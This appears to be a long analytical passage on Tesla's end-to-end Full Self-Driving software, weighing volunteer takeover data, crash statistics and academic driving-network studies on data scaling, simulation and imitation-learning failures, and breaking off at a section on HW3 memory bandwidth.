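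All of this has to run on the car's own computer, which has two AI4 chips with separate power supplies. Elluswamy (2026) told a CVPR workshop in June that each chip holds a copy of the network and that either can drive the car if the other fails. When both work, they check each other and share the load. A single network also takes about the same time to process every frame, whereas hand-written code with many branches may take longer in a complicated scene, when a delay matters most.

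Engineers can partly inspect an end-to-end network by training it to produce other outputs besides the controls, such as a 3D map of occupied space, the positions of traffic lights and road edges, or a sentence explaining a decision. Tesla also has it build a 3D scene out of millions of small coloured blobs, a technique called Gaussian splatting, so that engineers can view the surroundings from any angle. The usual methods can take half an hour to build such a scene, and Elluswamy says Tesla's takes a few hundred milliseconds. If a car parks too close to another car, engineers can use these outputs to check whether the network got the other car's position wrong, or got it right and steered badly. The car does not need most of these outputs to drive, so Tesla can omit them when the car is on the road.

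Elluswamy goes further and says that such outputs give some guarantee of safety, which seems too strong. The controls and the 3D map come from the same inner layers, but nothing forces the controls to depend on the map. A network could map a closed road correctly and still drive into it. The extra outputs help engineers find the cause of a mistake afterward. They probably also improve training, because a network that has to reconstruct the scene is less likely to learn false correlations.

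### The puddle

Elluswamy prefers one network to separate modules partly because its processing time is steady. He also argues that the interface between perception and planning loses information, that a network improves with more data and computing power while rules improve only when someone rewrites them, and that people's preferences are hard to write down. His favourite example of such a preference is whether to drive through a large puddle that covers the car's side of a two-way road or go round it on the wrong side. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), he calls this choice a "tiny trolley problem".

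A programmer might start by comparing costs. The car should go round if

*C*(puddle) > *p* × *C*(collision) + *C*(leaving the lane),

where each *C* is a cost and *p* is the probability of meeting an oncoming car. Suppose that going round takes four seconds and that everyone drives at 50 km/h. The Tesla covers about 56 metres in that time and an oncoming car covers another 56, so the road has to be clear for at least 110 metres. That gives a simple rule: cross the line if the list of objects contains no oncoming vehicle within 110 metres.

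The rule fails at a bend. The list contains no oncoming vehicle when the road is visibly empty or when a hedge hides it after 40 metres. The planner can't distinguish these cases unless perception also reports how far the car can see. Engineers can add that, but then they also need an entry for the puddle and its depth, and they need to allow for a car that might turn out of a side road and a pedestrian on the pavement who would get soaked. Each addition affects the others. At 80 km/h, the required distance grows to about 180 metres.

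In an end-to-end stack, the network learns from clips of drivers who went round puddles on open roads and drivers who stayed in lane before bends, so engineers don't have to write a rule that accounts for how far the car can see. Elluswamy makes the same argument with two other examples. One car waited for the last of several chickens to cross a road, and he joked that Tesla would need a chicken-leg detector to handle this in a modular stack. Another car backed up and drove round some geese that were standing still.

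The argument is good, but it is about the number of such cases. A competent team could write a decent puddle rule, but not thousands of rules that all work together. Elluswamy also overstates the contrast with his competitors when he says that every other company seems to use the modular approach, since Waymo trains its networks together too. His videos show successes that Tesla selected, not how often the car gets a puddle wrong. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* lists deep standing water among the things that version 15 should avoid better, so version 14 presumably did not always avoid it.

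### Clips, simulation and rewards

By Elluswamy's rough estimate, Tesla's cars produce 500 years of driving every day. The company could not store it all and would not want to, because most of it is uneventful highway driving. The car's software therefore selects clips to keep. It saves some when explicit conditions are met, and others when a small network detects the one kind of scene it was trained to spot, such as a school bus or a fire engine crossing. Tesla also compares what the driving network would have done with what the human driver did. A large disagreement often means that the network is failing to interpret the scene correctly.

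Elluswamy credits these clips for what he considers the best example of the system anticipating a crash. On a slippery highway, a car ahead began to skid away from the Tesla's path, hit the barrier and bounced back. The Tesla had started to brake before the impact, at about 4 metres per second squared, half the rate of hard braking on a dry road. A program that brakes only for objects moving towards its path would have braked later. A fleet of millions records enough skids for a network to learn how they usually end, which is the strongest argument for Tesla's way of dealing with rare events. This method works only for events that are rare for one driver but fairly common across the fleet.

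Even when trained on good clips, a network that predicts recorded driving very well may drive badly once its own actions affect what happens next. Elluswamy acknowledges this and considers evaluation the hardest problem. To test new software without waiting years for the same danger to recur, Tesla trained a second network as a simulator. It takes past video and an action, such as the driving network would produce, and generates the video that would follow. The simulator can learn from any recorded driving, good or bad, because it only has to learn what happens next. When Tesla connects the two networks, each one's output becomes the other's input, and the driving network drives through a generated world for minutes at a time.

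Tesla uses this simulator in two ways that matter for rare events. Engineers can replay an old failure with new software. In one case, a car had passed too close to a person walking a dog at night and the driver had intervened. In the replay, the newer network gave them more room. Engineers can also change a recording, for example by making a car in the next lane suddenly cut in while the rest of the traffic behaves as before. The replay of the dog walker left out a stop sign that was in the original scene. Elluswamy said the sign was not the important detail, and in that test he was probably right. But a simulator that omits stop signs could also get a rare collision wrong, particularly since it has few recordings of such collisions to learn from.

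The simulator also makes reinforcement learning practical. The network tries different actions, and training strengthens those that lead to rewards, which it receives for good results such as a long drive without a collision. Imitation can teach a network only what drivers in the clips did, but rewards can also teach it to recover from its own mistakes. Good drivers rarely make such mistakes, so they rarely demonstrate how to recover from them. Elluswamy has not said how much of Tesla's training works this way.

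### What the owners recorded

Tesla publishes no takeover figures for FSD, and Musk has told people to go by what drivers post on social media, according to Electrek. The best public record is the FSD Community Tracker, a website run by Tesla owner Elias Martinez. Volunteers log problems on the car's screen as they drive and upload them later, and the site recognizes its top contributors each week, according to Fortune (2025). The site separates critical takeovers, which the driver considers necessary for safety, from those made out of discomfort or impatience.

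Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, extracted the underlying data in mid-2026, including records for 387 volunteers.

| Version | Computer | Miles between critical takeovers | Drives without a critical takeover | Drives without any takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | HW3 and AI4 | 177 | 92.2% | 57.0% |
| 12.5 | HW3 and AI4 | 273 | 93.2% | 74.0% |
| 13.2 | AI4 | 444 | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| 14.1 | AI4, early users | 9,263 | 99.8% | 84.1% |
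| 14.2 | AI4 | 1,642 | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| 14.3 | AI4 | 1,750 | 99.0% | 64.5% |

The figure for version 14.1 is almost certainly a fluke of a small sample. If the early users had one critical takeover in 9,263 miles, the true average could be anywhere from about 1,700 to more than 300,000 miles per takeover. Roth also attributes the figure to small numbers and calls the uncertainty extremely wide, but the error bars in the chart run only from 9,138 to 9,388 miles, which makes the error bars for the other versions hard to trust too.

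Early figures for new versions have been too high before. Electrek counted 331 miles between critical takeovers in the first 1,591 miles of reports on version 12.5, but the average for all 12.5 updates was later 183. Tesla had promised that version 13 would go five to six times as far as 12.5 between necessary takeovers. Electrek found 489 miles, or 2.7 times as far, and the highway figure had fallen from 723 to 624 miles as more reports came in. Even for a version with many reports, the figures depend on who counts and when. For version 12.3.6, TechNode reported 372 miles in May 2024, and Electrek reported 181 soon afterwards.

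Some of the apparent progress from version 12 to version 13 may also come from the hardware, because the figures for version 12 include HW3 cars and those for version 13 do not. Comparing 13.2 with 14.2 and 14.3 avoids this problem because all those cars had AI4. Between those versions, the average distance between critical takeovers rose about fourfold. Roth puts the gain at five to eight times, which is more than these averages support. The share of drives with a critical takeover fell by a similar factor, from 3.5 per cent to about 1 per cent.

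Volunteers are not typical drivers, and the group may have changed along with the software. Tesla gave version 14.2 to its whole North American AI4 fleet with a free trial, which could have brought in beginners who take over more readily. Roth tested this by leaving out everyone with fewer than 50 miles, and the share of drives without a critical takeover changed by at most half a percentage point. Comparing the same people on both versions should be a better test, but only 17 volunteers could be compared on versions 13 and 14. Their share of drives without a critical takeover rose by only 1.6 percentage points on average.

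That small gain understates the improvement because the comparison leaves out the drivers who improved most. The data give no rate for a volunteer who had no critical takeovers on a version, so anyone with a perfect record on version 14 is excluded. Roth found no critical takeovers in 76 per cent of the volunteer records for version 14. The 17 drivers left in the comparison all had at least one critical takeover on that version.

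Other influences are harder to correct. Owners choose their own roads and can drive themselves in bad weather. On city streets alone, Fortune reported in January 2025, the average was only 40 miles on version 13, up from 21 before. Since version 14.3.3, the screen has also shown drivers how many miles they have gone without a takeover, and the count resets to zero when they intervene. The experienced tester Chuck Cook warned that owners would try to protect their streak, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*. Putting off a takeover to keep a streak would be dangerous and would make the software look better than it is.

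Outside testers are stricter than owners. The independent evaluation of version 12.5 counted takeovers of all kinds and found one every 13 miles, while the tracker's early figure for the same version was 44 miles. Nobody seems to have repeated that evaluation on versions 13 and 14, so the evidence for the fourfold gain comes from the volunteers' data.

Tesla says version 15 has improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold, but it hasn't published the old rate or the new one. Faisal reports Electrek's estimate that this would mean about 50,000 miles between critical takeovers. To establish that with 95 per cent confidence, volunteers would have to drive about 150,000 miles without a critical takeover. According to Electrek, volunteers reported a little over 50,000 miles on version 13.2 during 2025. Elluswamy has named 700,000 miles as the level needed for unsupervised driving, which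 is about how far human drivers go between collisions. Electrek's estimate for version 15 is one-fourteenth of that.

### Crashes with a supervisor at the wheel

In February 2026, Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles driven with FSD engaged in North America, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. A major collision is roughly one that sets off an airbag or leaves the car needing a tow.

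How good Tesla's crash figures look depends on what they are compared with. Tesla calculates the American average by dividing the miles that all vehicles travel by a federal estimate of the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one car needed towing. It then splits the result between highways and other roads using the proportions from its own manually driven cars, and concedes that its assumptions could push the average up or down. The safety researcher Phil Koopman objects that the average American car is more than 12 years old and often lacks modern safety features. He adds in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla's comparison group "without active safety" consists of Teslas from before 2014.

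Comparing FSD with newer Teslas that people drive themselves, with automatic emergency braking and similar features on, avoids both problems. Tesla's *Article 39* evidence for 2025 shows fewer major collisions per mile for cars on FSD than for the manually driven cars. EVwire gives the reduction as 69 per cent on arterial roads, 45 per cent on highways and 40 per cent on local streets. Because each figure covers one type of road, FSD's larger share of easy highway miles can't explain the result. Drivers may still switch FSD off when conditions get difficult, which would count the hardest miles as manual driving.

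More importantly, Tesla's figures compare a human driving alone with a human supervising FSD. The tracker's average for version 14 in June 2026 was about 1,950 miles between critical takeovers, which implies some 2,700 takeovers for each major collision. Most of those takeovers probably did not prevent a serious crash, but if even one in a hundred did, the software alone would have a major collision about every 195,000 miles, or 27 times the published rate. Tesla's crash statistics are evidence that supervised FSD can be safe, but they provide very little information about how well the software would drive unsupervised.

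They are also a poor guide to progress between versions, because Tesla pools the miles of several versions. Federal crash reports have the same problem. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, found a record 236 reported crashes of Teslas on Autopilot or FSD for July 2026, four of them fatal. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 950 crashes in which airbags deployed from January to September, far more than a year earlier, and argues that crashes grew faster than miles. But the share of FSD miles driven off the highway also rose, from 36 to 42 per cent. City driving is harder, so the overall crash rate could have risen even if the software had not changed.

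### Which part of the software made the difference

Whenever Tesla changed the architecture, it changed other things too. Elluswamy says the company is betting on larger networks, more data, more computing power for training and more rewards together. Version 15 has ten times the parameters of its predecessor and a vision encoder trained on millions of internet videos. To isolate the effect of the architecture, Tesla would have to train a modular stack and an end-to-end stack on the same data with the same computing power, and it has published no such test.

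The tracker suggests that giving up written rules did not by itself make the cars much safer. Version 10.12 went 128 miles between critical takeovers and version 11.4 went 208, so the old design was still improving. The first widely used end-to-end version, 12.3, went 177 miles, no better than 11.4. The monthly figures slightly favor the new design. About 7 per cent of drives included a critical takeover from April to August 2023, when version 11 was current, compared with about 5 per cent in the same months of 2024, under version 12. TechNode reports that Gu Junli, a former Tesla engineer who now runs a self-driving company for the carmaker Chery, called version 12 "a great leap forward" in applicability and user experience. Owners might well notice smoother driving, which a count of critical takeovers does not measure.

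The fourfold gain came later, between versions 13 and 14, when the stack was already end-to-end. This suggests that it came more from the network's size, data and training than from the architecture. The architecture still matters, because extra clips do little for a hand-written planner. The switch itself probably improved highway driving, since Fortune notes that part of the apparent jump from version 12.5 to 13 disappears if one counts only the 12.5 updates released after the highway rules were removed.

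Software can also make the same car worse. Version 14.3.2 came with a rewritten compiler, the program that translates the network into instructions for the chip. Roth blames it for the return of needless braking and navigation errors. The share of drives without any takeover fell from 83 per cent on version 14.2 to 65 per cent on 14.3, while critical takeovers hardly changed. The next update began to reverse the drop.

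In cars with AI4, neither the cameras nor the computer prevented a large improvement after version 13. The computer can evidently run a much larger network too, since it runs version 15. It is still unclear whether the cameras will be good enough for unsupervised driving. The volunteers' most common reasons for taking over on version 14 were lane problems and navigation or map errors, which better sensors would mostly not fix. But the volunteers could choose to drive manually in fog, so their reports may understate failures caused by bad visibility.

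Even the newer software still has trouble with rare events. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes a driver's August 2026 report that a Tesla on version 14.3.7 did not stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train. Railway crossings are common, and Tesla's fleet must have recorded many of them. If the cameras had a clear view, more footage of crossings may not be enough to prevent another such failure.

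## Experiments that keep the cameras and change the training

Unlike Tesla's updates, laboratory experiments can change a network's size, data or training method one at a time while keeping the cameras the same. Researchers test the resulting networks in two ways, which often produce different results. An open-loop test compares the path a network plans with the path a human driver took in a recording. A closed-loop test lets the network drive, usually in a simulator, so each decision affects what the cameras record next.

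### What more data buys

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a driving network improves with more data. They trained one camera-only design on ten sets of driving recordings from the chip maker NVIDIA. The sets double in size from 16 hours to 8,192 hours, and each contains all the smaller ones. The largest covers more than 400,000 km in over ten countries.

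The network receives one image from the front camera, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation instruction such as a turn ahead. It outputs the positions the car should reach over the next three seconds. The error is the distance between the last of these positions and where the human driver actually was.

Cars often drive along the same street many times. If one trip were in the training data and another in the test data, the network could do well by memorising the street. The researchers therefore divided the map into cells and grouped all trips that shared a cell, directly or through other trips. They put each whole group in either the training data or the test data. The test roads were new to the network, but both sets had a similar mix of daylight, road surfaces and road types.

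In many kinds of machine learning, error falls with the amount of data according to a power law:

*E* = *b* × *D*⁻ᵃ,

where *E* is the error, *D* is the amount of data, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to their results. Suppose that *a* is 0.2. To halve the error, the data must grow by a factor *k* for which *k*⁻⁰·² = ½, which gives *k* = 2⁵ = 32. A company with 1,000 hours of driving would need 32,000 hours to halve its error and about a million to halve it again. If *a* were 0.4, each halving would take only 5.7 times as much data.

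The formula fit NVIDIA's results better with a constant added. The constant represents the error that would remain even with unlimited data.

| Manoeuvre | Share of the recordings | Fitted exponent | Error with 8,192 hours | Floor, relative to the error with 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | −0.41 | 0.88 m | 55% |
| Lane changes | 3.0% | −0.35 | 1.54 m | 64% |
| Turns | 5.2% | not comparable | 1.73 m | about 58% |

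The errors on turns fitted a different formula, so their exponent has another meaning, but that formula also implies a floor. The floors matter more than the exponents. For all manoeuvres together, the floor is only about 7 per cent below the error the network had reached with 8,192 hours, so by this fit no amount of data could halve the error. Naumann and colleagues estimate that the network would need another 4,000 hours to improve by 1 per cent and another 273,000 to improve by 5 per cent. Even these estimates are probably too low, because a fit to the smaller sets had predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

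Much of the error floor came from the network. When the researchers enlarged its image-processing part, raising the total from 18 to 32 million parameters, it needed only about 3,000 hours to match the old network's best result. The camera had not changed, so the images must have contained useful information that the smaller network missed. Adding two side cameras hardly changed the overall error, though it reduced error by 4 to 5 per cent in turns and lane changes.

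The closed-loop results were much worse. In two simulated highway scenarios with little traffic, the networks only had to stay on the road. The average distance they drove before leaving it rose until the training data reached 256 hours, then stayed at around 1 km, or 36 seconds at 100 km/h. Training on 32 times as much data brought no further gain, although the open-loop error kept falling. Enlarging the planning part of the network did not help, and neither did altering the training images to resemble the simulator's. A person could easily follow a lane in a picture from the front camera, so the camera probably was not what limited the networks.

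*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger study at Waymo, which used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers over 5.6 million miles. The network receives the positions and speeds of road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. Waymo's perception software has already worked these out, so the network does not process camera images. It uses five seconds of this history to predict how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds.

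The Waymo team trained 84 networks, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, using seven budgets of computing power. The best number of parameters grew roughly as *C*⁰·⁶³ and the best number of training examples as *C*⁰·⁴⁴, where *C* is the budget. With ten times the computing power, a developer should therefore use a network about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples. The best networks were about 50 times smaller than language models trained on the same budget, which makes them easier to run in a car. These results apply only to prediction and planning. A network that also processes camera images, as Tesla's does, needs much more computation.

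Waymo's networks did keep improving in closed-loop tests. The team trained them briefly to follow a route and let them drive through 30-second simulated scenes. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as the training budget grew, though the decline again slowed towards a floor. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their budgets cover too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving performance.

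Several differences could explain why NVIDIA's network stalled and Waymo's did not. NVIDIA's learned from real images but had to drive using simulated ones, while Waymo's received a list of objects, which looks much the same in real and simulated driving. NVIDIA's also received input from only a single moment, while Waymo's received five seconds of history and chose each move from 128 candidate paths.

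Waymo also tested whether a network can learn from drivers it only observes. The team removed the Waymo car's own path from the training data, then had the network predict it. Training on ten miles of observing other road users helped as much as training on two or three miles of the safety driver's driving. That is encouraging for any company with cameras on the road, but all these observations came from Waymo's cars and their sensors.

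### Changing what the network has to predict

Researchers can also keep the camera the same and change what the network has to predict, as Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) did in *DriveVLA-W0*. They trained two versions of a large network on 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million frames from a front camera. Such a network normally learns only from the human driver's path, which here consists of six points. Li and colleagues consider this far too little feedback for a network with billions of parameters. They also made it predict camera images so that it would have to learn how the scene changes as the car moves.

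In one version, going from 700,000 to 70 million frames reduced the average path error by 4 per cent when the network learned from paths alone and by 34 per cent when it also predicted images. In the other version, the same increase reduced the error by 22 per cent without image prediction and 21 per cent with it. Li and colleagues conclude that predicting images makes extra data more valuable, but their path errors support that only for the first version.

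At the largest scale, image prediction reduced the collision rate in both versions, by 20 and 16 per cent. At 700,000 frames, the results were mixed, with a higher path error in one version and a higher collision rate in the other. The test set had only 100 scenarios, and the tests were open-loop.

The same researchers compared three methods of generating the path. On a public set of about 100,000 frames, the method that outputs the whole path at once did best, and the one that builds it step by step did worst. On 70 million frames, the order was reversed. The researchers used different measures for the two sets, but the reversal is still a reason to be careful with conclusions from small experiments, which most academic work on driving has to rely on.

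### Why imitation fails when the network drives

All the networks described so far learned by imitation. Imitation learning treats each recorded moment as independent, but on the road each decision affects the car's next position.

A car travelling at 90 km/h and pointing one degree away from the direction of its lane moves sideways by 0.44 metres a second. In a 3.5-metre lane, a car 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so it reaches the line in just under two seconds. Good drivers rarely get into that position, so the training data contains few examples of it, and the network is likely to make a larger error just when it needs to recover. Researchers call this mismatch between the situations in the training data and those that result from the network's own driving *covariate shift*.

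If a network makes *T* decisions, gets each one wrong with a small probability *p*, and each mistake affects only its own moment, the expected number of bad moments is *pT*. If the network can never recover, a mistake also spoils every later moment, and the expected number is about *pT*²/2. At ten decisions a second for a minute, *T* is 600. If *p* is one in 10,000, the expected number of bad moments is 0.06 in the first case and 18 in the second. An open-loop test would not reveal this difference, because it puts the car back on the human driver's path before every decision.

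The second problem is that a network that receives the car's recent motion can learn to copy it. A driver's steering angle is nearly the same as it was a tenth of a second earlier, so the network can get a very low open-loop error by continuing the motion and largely ignoring the road. This works on a recording because a competent human produced the motion, but when the network drives, it continues its own mistakes. Naumann and colleagues left the past out of their network's input partly for this reason.

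### Results in AlpaSim

NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator exposes these problems. It rebuilds real streets from recordings and renders what the cameras would see from wherever the simulated car goes, so a network can leave the path the human driver took. In NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim challenge, a run scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed too far from its route. Otherwise the score depended on how far the car got compared with the human driver, and covering 80 per cent of the human's distance earned the full score of 1.

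*AutoE2E* (Autoware Foundation Robotaxi Working Group, 2026) describes an open-source project that is a clear example of copying. Its network receives images from six cameras, a detailed map, the route and 6.4 seconds of the car's past motion. The version later tested in AlpaSim had come fourth of eight models in an open-loop comparison on German roads. In AlpaSim, it completed five scenes without a collision, but in four of them it left the road 2.5 to 4.1 seconds after taking control.

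The group traced the failure to the car's record of how fast it had been turning. When the record showed a slight turn, the network continued it, and the record then showed a longer turn. When the group replayed the drives with this part of the input set to zero, the planned path stayed within about two degrees of straight. The group has not yet let the network drive with the record set to zero. Doing so might keep a slight drift from growing, but a car that already points off the road also has to steer back.

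A network can learn to steer back on course if its training includes the positions its own driving leads to. Gao, Liu and colleagues did this in *Lao Siji* (2026) with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They left its image-processing part unchanged and trained about 5 per cent of its parameters. The original system scored 0.377 on 433 scenes, partly because it has no route input and can't turn at junctions. After they added a route input and trained it on recordings of human driving, it scored 0.766.

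Then the researchers let the network drive. Whenever it drifted, separate software with access to the map calculated a path that would bring the car back within two to three seconds, and the network trained on these corrections. After five rounds of driving and retraining, it scored 0.908, a gain of 0.142. The last three rounds together added only 0.027 of that gain. When Gao and colleagues left the corrections out of the final training, the score fell by 0.117, so the gain did not come just from training for longer. The process took about 34 hours on a single graphics card, and neither the cameras nor the image processing changed.

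The number of scenes that scored zero fell from 91 to 35. The car left the road or its route in 16 scenes, down from 56, but collisions with something in front stayed at 15. The corrections taught the car only how to steer. Braking still depended on openpilot's original estimate of the vehicle ahead and on a hand-written speed rule. Without that rule, front collisions rose from 15 to 76.

Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, found a similar weakness in a network that drives with one front camera. It caused collisions in an average of 34 of 150 scenes. In 64 per cent of its front collisions, its last plan included no slowing down. They then added a standard object detector and a written rule that brakes when the gap closes too fast. The number of scenes in which the car caused a collision fell to 11, and the average score rose from 0.517 to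 0.599.

The detector used images from the same camera as the driving network. Those images evidently contained enough information to avoid most of the collisions, but the learned planner had not acted on it. This is some of the most direct evidence that software can fail even when the sensors supply the necessary information. It also gives some support to Lu Guangquan's argument, made after the Dongchedi tests, that written rules provide stronger failsafes.

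With the rule, however, the number of scenes in which another car hit the test car from behind rose from 15 to about 24. The researchers had tuned the braking thresholds on the same 150 scenes, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Hiratsuka and colleagues suspect that their network, too, relies on its own past motion. They randomly hid that history during training, a common remedy, but saw no clear improvement.

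### A low error and a bad drive

If open-loop tests ranked networks correctly, developers could mostly do without simulators. Gao and colleagues tested six models in AlpaSim and on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark that scores the path a network plans from a recorded situation but doesn't let the network continue driving.

| Model | NAVSIM score (out of 100) | AlpaSim score (out of 1) | Trained in AlpaSim |
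|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | no |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | no |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | no |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | yes |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | yes |
| openpilot, original | 82.0 | 0.377 | no |

The three best models on NAVSIM each failed at least half of the AlpaSim scenes. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two models that did well were trained in the simulator and the others were trained without its images. But that difference does not arise within Gao and colleagues' own experiments, where a version trained for longer on human recordings had the lowest open-loop error of its group and added the most at-fault failures.

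On NAVSIM, the basic form of Li and colleagues' network scored 88.4 with one front camera. The best system with lidar in their comparison, which also used three cameras, scored 88.3. This suggests that good training can make up for fewer sensors when planning a path a few seconds ahead, but the scores are little evidence of whether the car would stay on the road for the next minute.

*Beyond Planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled example, using a system that drives in a simulated town with cameras and lidar. In the standard version, training compares the simulated car's motion with the human-designed example of good driving. Another version learned to reproduce the recorded steering and pedal commands directly. It had the lowest steering error in the offline tests, 0.0094 against 0.0145, but it drove worse, scoring 62.0 against 69.3 on 52 difficult routes.

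The recordings contain four commands a second, but the car carries out 20. A network can therefore match every recorded command without reproducing the motion between them. The low steering error was only one offline measure. The version that copied commands had higher errors in position and speed, so a developer who checked those would have had some warning. That version also trained without examples of recovering from a wrong speed, which could explain part of the difference.

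Wang and colleagues also tested adding the car's acceleration to the network's input. The offline errors in position and speed hardly changed, but the driving score fell from 69.3 to 60.3. The network had learned to infer its previous command from the acceleration and repeat it. After a gear change briefly interrupted the power, the low acceleration led it to command little throttle, which kept the acceleration low. With only 52 routes, the fall in the score is just short of statistical significance, but the researchers could observe the mechanism directly.

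### What the simulators leave out

The other cars in these AlpaSim tests repeat their recorded movements and do not react. If the simulated car stops properly but sets off two seconds later than the human driver did, a recorded car behind may drive into it. The scoring also ignores traffic lights and penalises slow progress. Gao and colleagues tried making their car stop exactly where the human had, for the same length of time, and the score did not measurably improve. A simulator like this is much better for testing whether a car stays in its lane than whether it gives way.

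Some of Gao and colleagues' results support this. The corrective training raised the score by 0.30 in left turns and 0.38 in right turns, but it made no clear difference in scenes with crossing traffic. In the front collisions where they could compare timing, the simulated car was usually ahead of the human driver, typically by two seconds. It had reached the conflict too early, and the recorded traffic could not brake for it.

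A network trained on simulated images may also learn to recognise the simulator. This does not seem to explain the whole gain, since the network's image-processing part stayed fixed and its score on HUGSIM, a different simulator, rose from 0.182 to 0.460 without further training. The researchers report their method's score on the same 433 scenes they used to develop it, but an earlier version came third in the challenge on scenes that the entrants could not see. These results do not show how the network would drive a real car, with real delays in the brakes and steering.

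The most important limit is that reconstructed scenes come from recordings. AlpaSim can show a recorded street from a new position, but it needs a recording of a mattress on the freeway to reconstruct that scene. For rare events, simulation therefore depends on the same supply of recordings as ordinary training.

### How many rare events a fleet records

If an event happens on average once in a million kilometres, the expected number in NVIDIA's 400,000 km of recordings is 0.4. If such events occur independently, there is a 67 per cent chance (e⁻⁰·⁴) that the recordings contain none. Waymo's 5.6 million miles, or about 9 million km, would typically contain about nine. A consumer fleet that drives 5 billion km would meet the event about 5,000 times.

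A company can train on an event its cars encounter only if it keeps the recording. At an average of 50 km/h, 5 billion km takes 100 million hours. If the company kept a random 8,192 hours of that, it would again expect 0.4 examples, no more than NVIDIA had. The advantage of a large fleet therefore depends almost entirely on how well the cars select which moments to keep.

Even a good detector would send back mostly false alarms. If it caught 90 per cent of the real events and raised a false alarm once every 1,000 km, the company would receive 4,500 real clips and 5 million false ones, so about one clip in 1,100 would be useful. At 30 seconds each, the clips would total some 42,000 hours, five times NVIDIA's largest training set. For half the clips to be useful, the detector would have to raise a false alarm only about once in a million kilometres. A larger network in a data centre can help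 by sorting the clips again, since it doesn't have to run in the car.

Someone also has to specify in advance what a detector should look for. Tesla avoids this problem by comparing the network's plan with the driver's action, but this misses events that the network and the driver both handled badly, and events that neither responded to because they had no consequences.

The evidence favours choosing rare scenes over collecting more driving at random. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues trained an end-to-end system on 30,000 hours of driving from 23 kinds of scenario. Baniodeh and colleagues report that increasing the share of long-tail scenarios brought significant gains. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result as showing that extra rare scenarios help more than a random selection. This fits NVIDIA's data, in which lane keeping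 would make up more than nine tenths of any random addition. The evidence does not show how a system would handle an event outside the 23 kinds of scenario.

### New places and new events

Training on more ordinary data may not enable a network to detect danger in time. Jeon and colleagues trained networks on up to 80,000 recorded scenes. They then tested whether a linear probe, a simple classifier, could extract another vehicle's position one to four seconds in the future from a network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, the network has in effect predicted where that vehicle will go.

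With more data, the networks became better at ignoring distant vehicles but remained poor at picking out the vehicle that mattered most. Before near-collisions, the prediction of that vehicle's path often appeared too late to be useful. Correcting the prediction inside the network usually made the planned path safer. These networks receive the positions of other vehicles directly instead of processing images, so a better camera or an added lidar could not have helped.

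The training method mattered here too. A network that learned by reinforcement had much lower collision rates than one that imitated human drivers, although it trained on at most 10,000 scenes, an eighth as many as the largest imitation run. But it had an advantage, because the researchers tested it in the same simulator it had trained in. Both kinds of network drove worse when the researchers removed vehicles at random, apparently because they had come to rely on surrounding traffic even when it was irrelevant.

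There is better evidence that networks can generalise to new places than to new kinds of event. NVIDIA tested a network in regions separate from those used for training and found that it could keep its lane on roads it had never seen. Li and colleagues trained networks first on ordinary driving and then on a smaller set of difficult manoeuvres. Several networks that learned only from paths performed worse than they would have without the first stage, because it made them too used to ordinary manoeuvres. The networks that also predicted images benefited from the first stage. But all the networks trained on difficult manoeuvres before the test, so the experiment does not show whether they could handle kinds of event they had never seen.

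A stricter experiment would remove every clip of one kind of event, such as an animal on the road, from the training data and then test the network on that event. The NVIDIA and Waymo studies did not do this. Dongchedi's test with a dummy boar may have come close to this unintentionally, but only the carmakers know whether their training data contained any boars.

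## Tesla's older computer and the limit of memory bandwidth

In NVIDIA's experiment, a larger network performed better with the same camera images. But a larger network helps a car only if the on-board computer can run it in time. About four million Teslas probably can't run the network they need because they have HW3, the computer generation before AI4. Tesla develops one line of software for both computers, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the computer matters.

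### What Tesla promised

In 2016 Tesla told buyers that every car it was making had full self-driving hardware, according to Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026). The second-generation computer in those cars proved too weak, and Tesla replaced it with HW3 (Electrek, 2025). From 2019 the company built HW3 into new cars and again told buyers they had all the hardware they needed. It charged up to $15,000 for the FSD software on that basis, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory*.

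Quartz (2026) dates the HW3 cars from 2019 to early 2023, but Tesla's German factory kept installing the computer until spring 2024, according to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026). WinFuture also cites an estimate that only about 300,000 owners of these cars bought FSD.

Tesla gave up the promise gradually. Musk conceded in January 2025 that HW3 was not powerful enough for unsupervised driving. That October the finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, partly took this back, saying that Tesla had "not completely given up on hardware 3". According to Alvarez's *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (2026), Musk told investors in April 2026 that HW3 "simply does not have the capability" to drive unsupervised because it has only an eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth.

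### Why memory bandwidth limits a network

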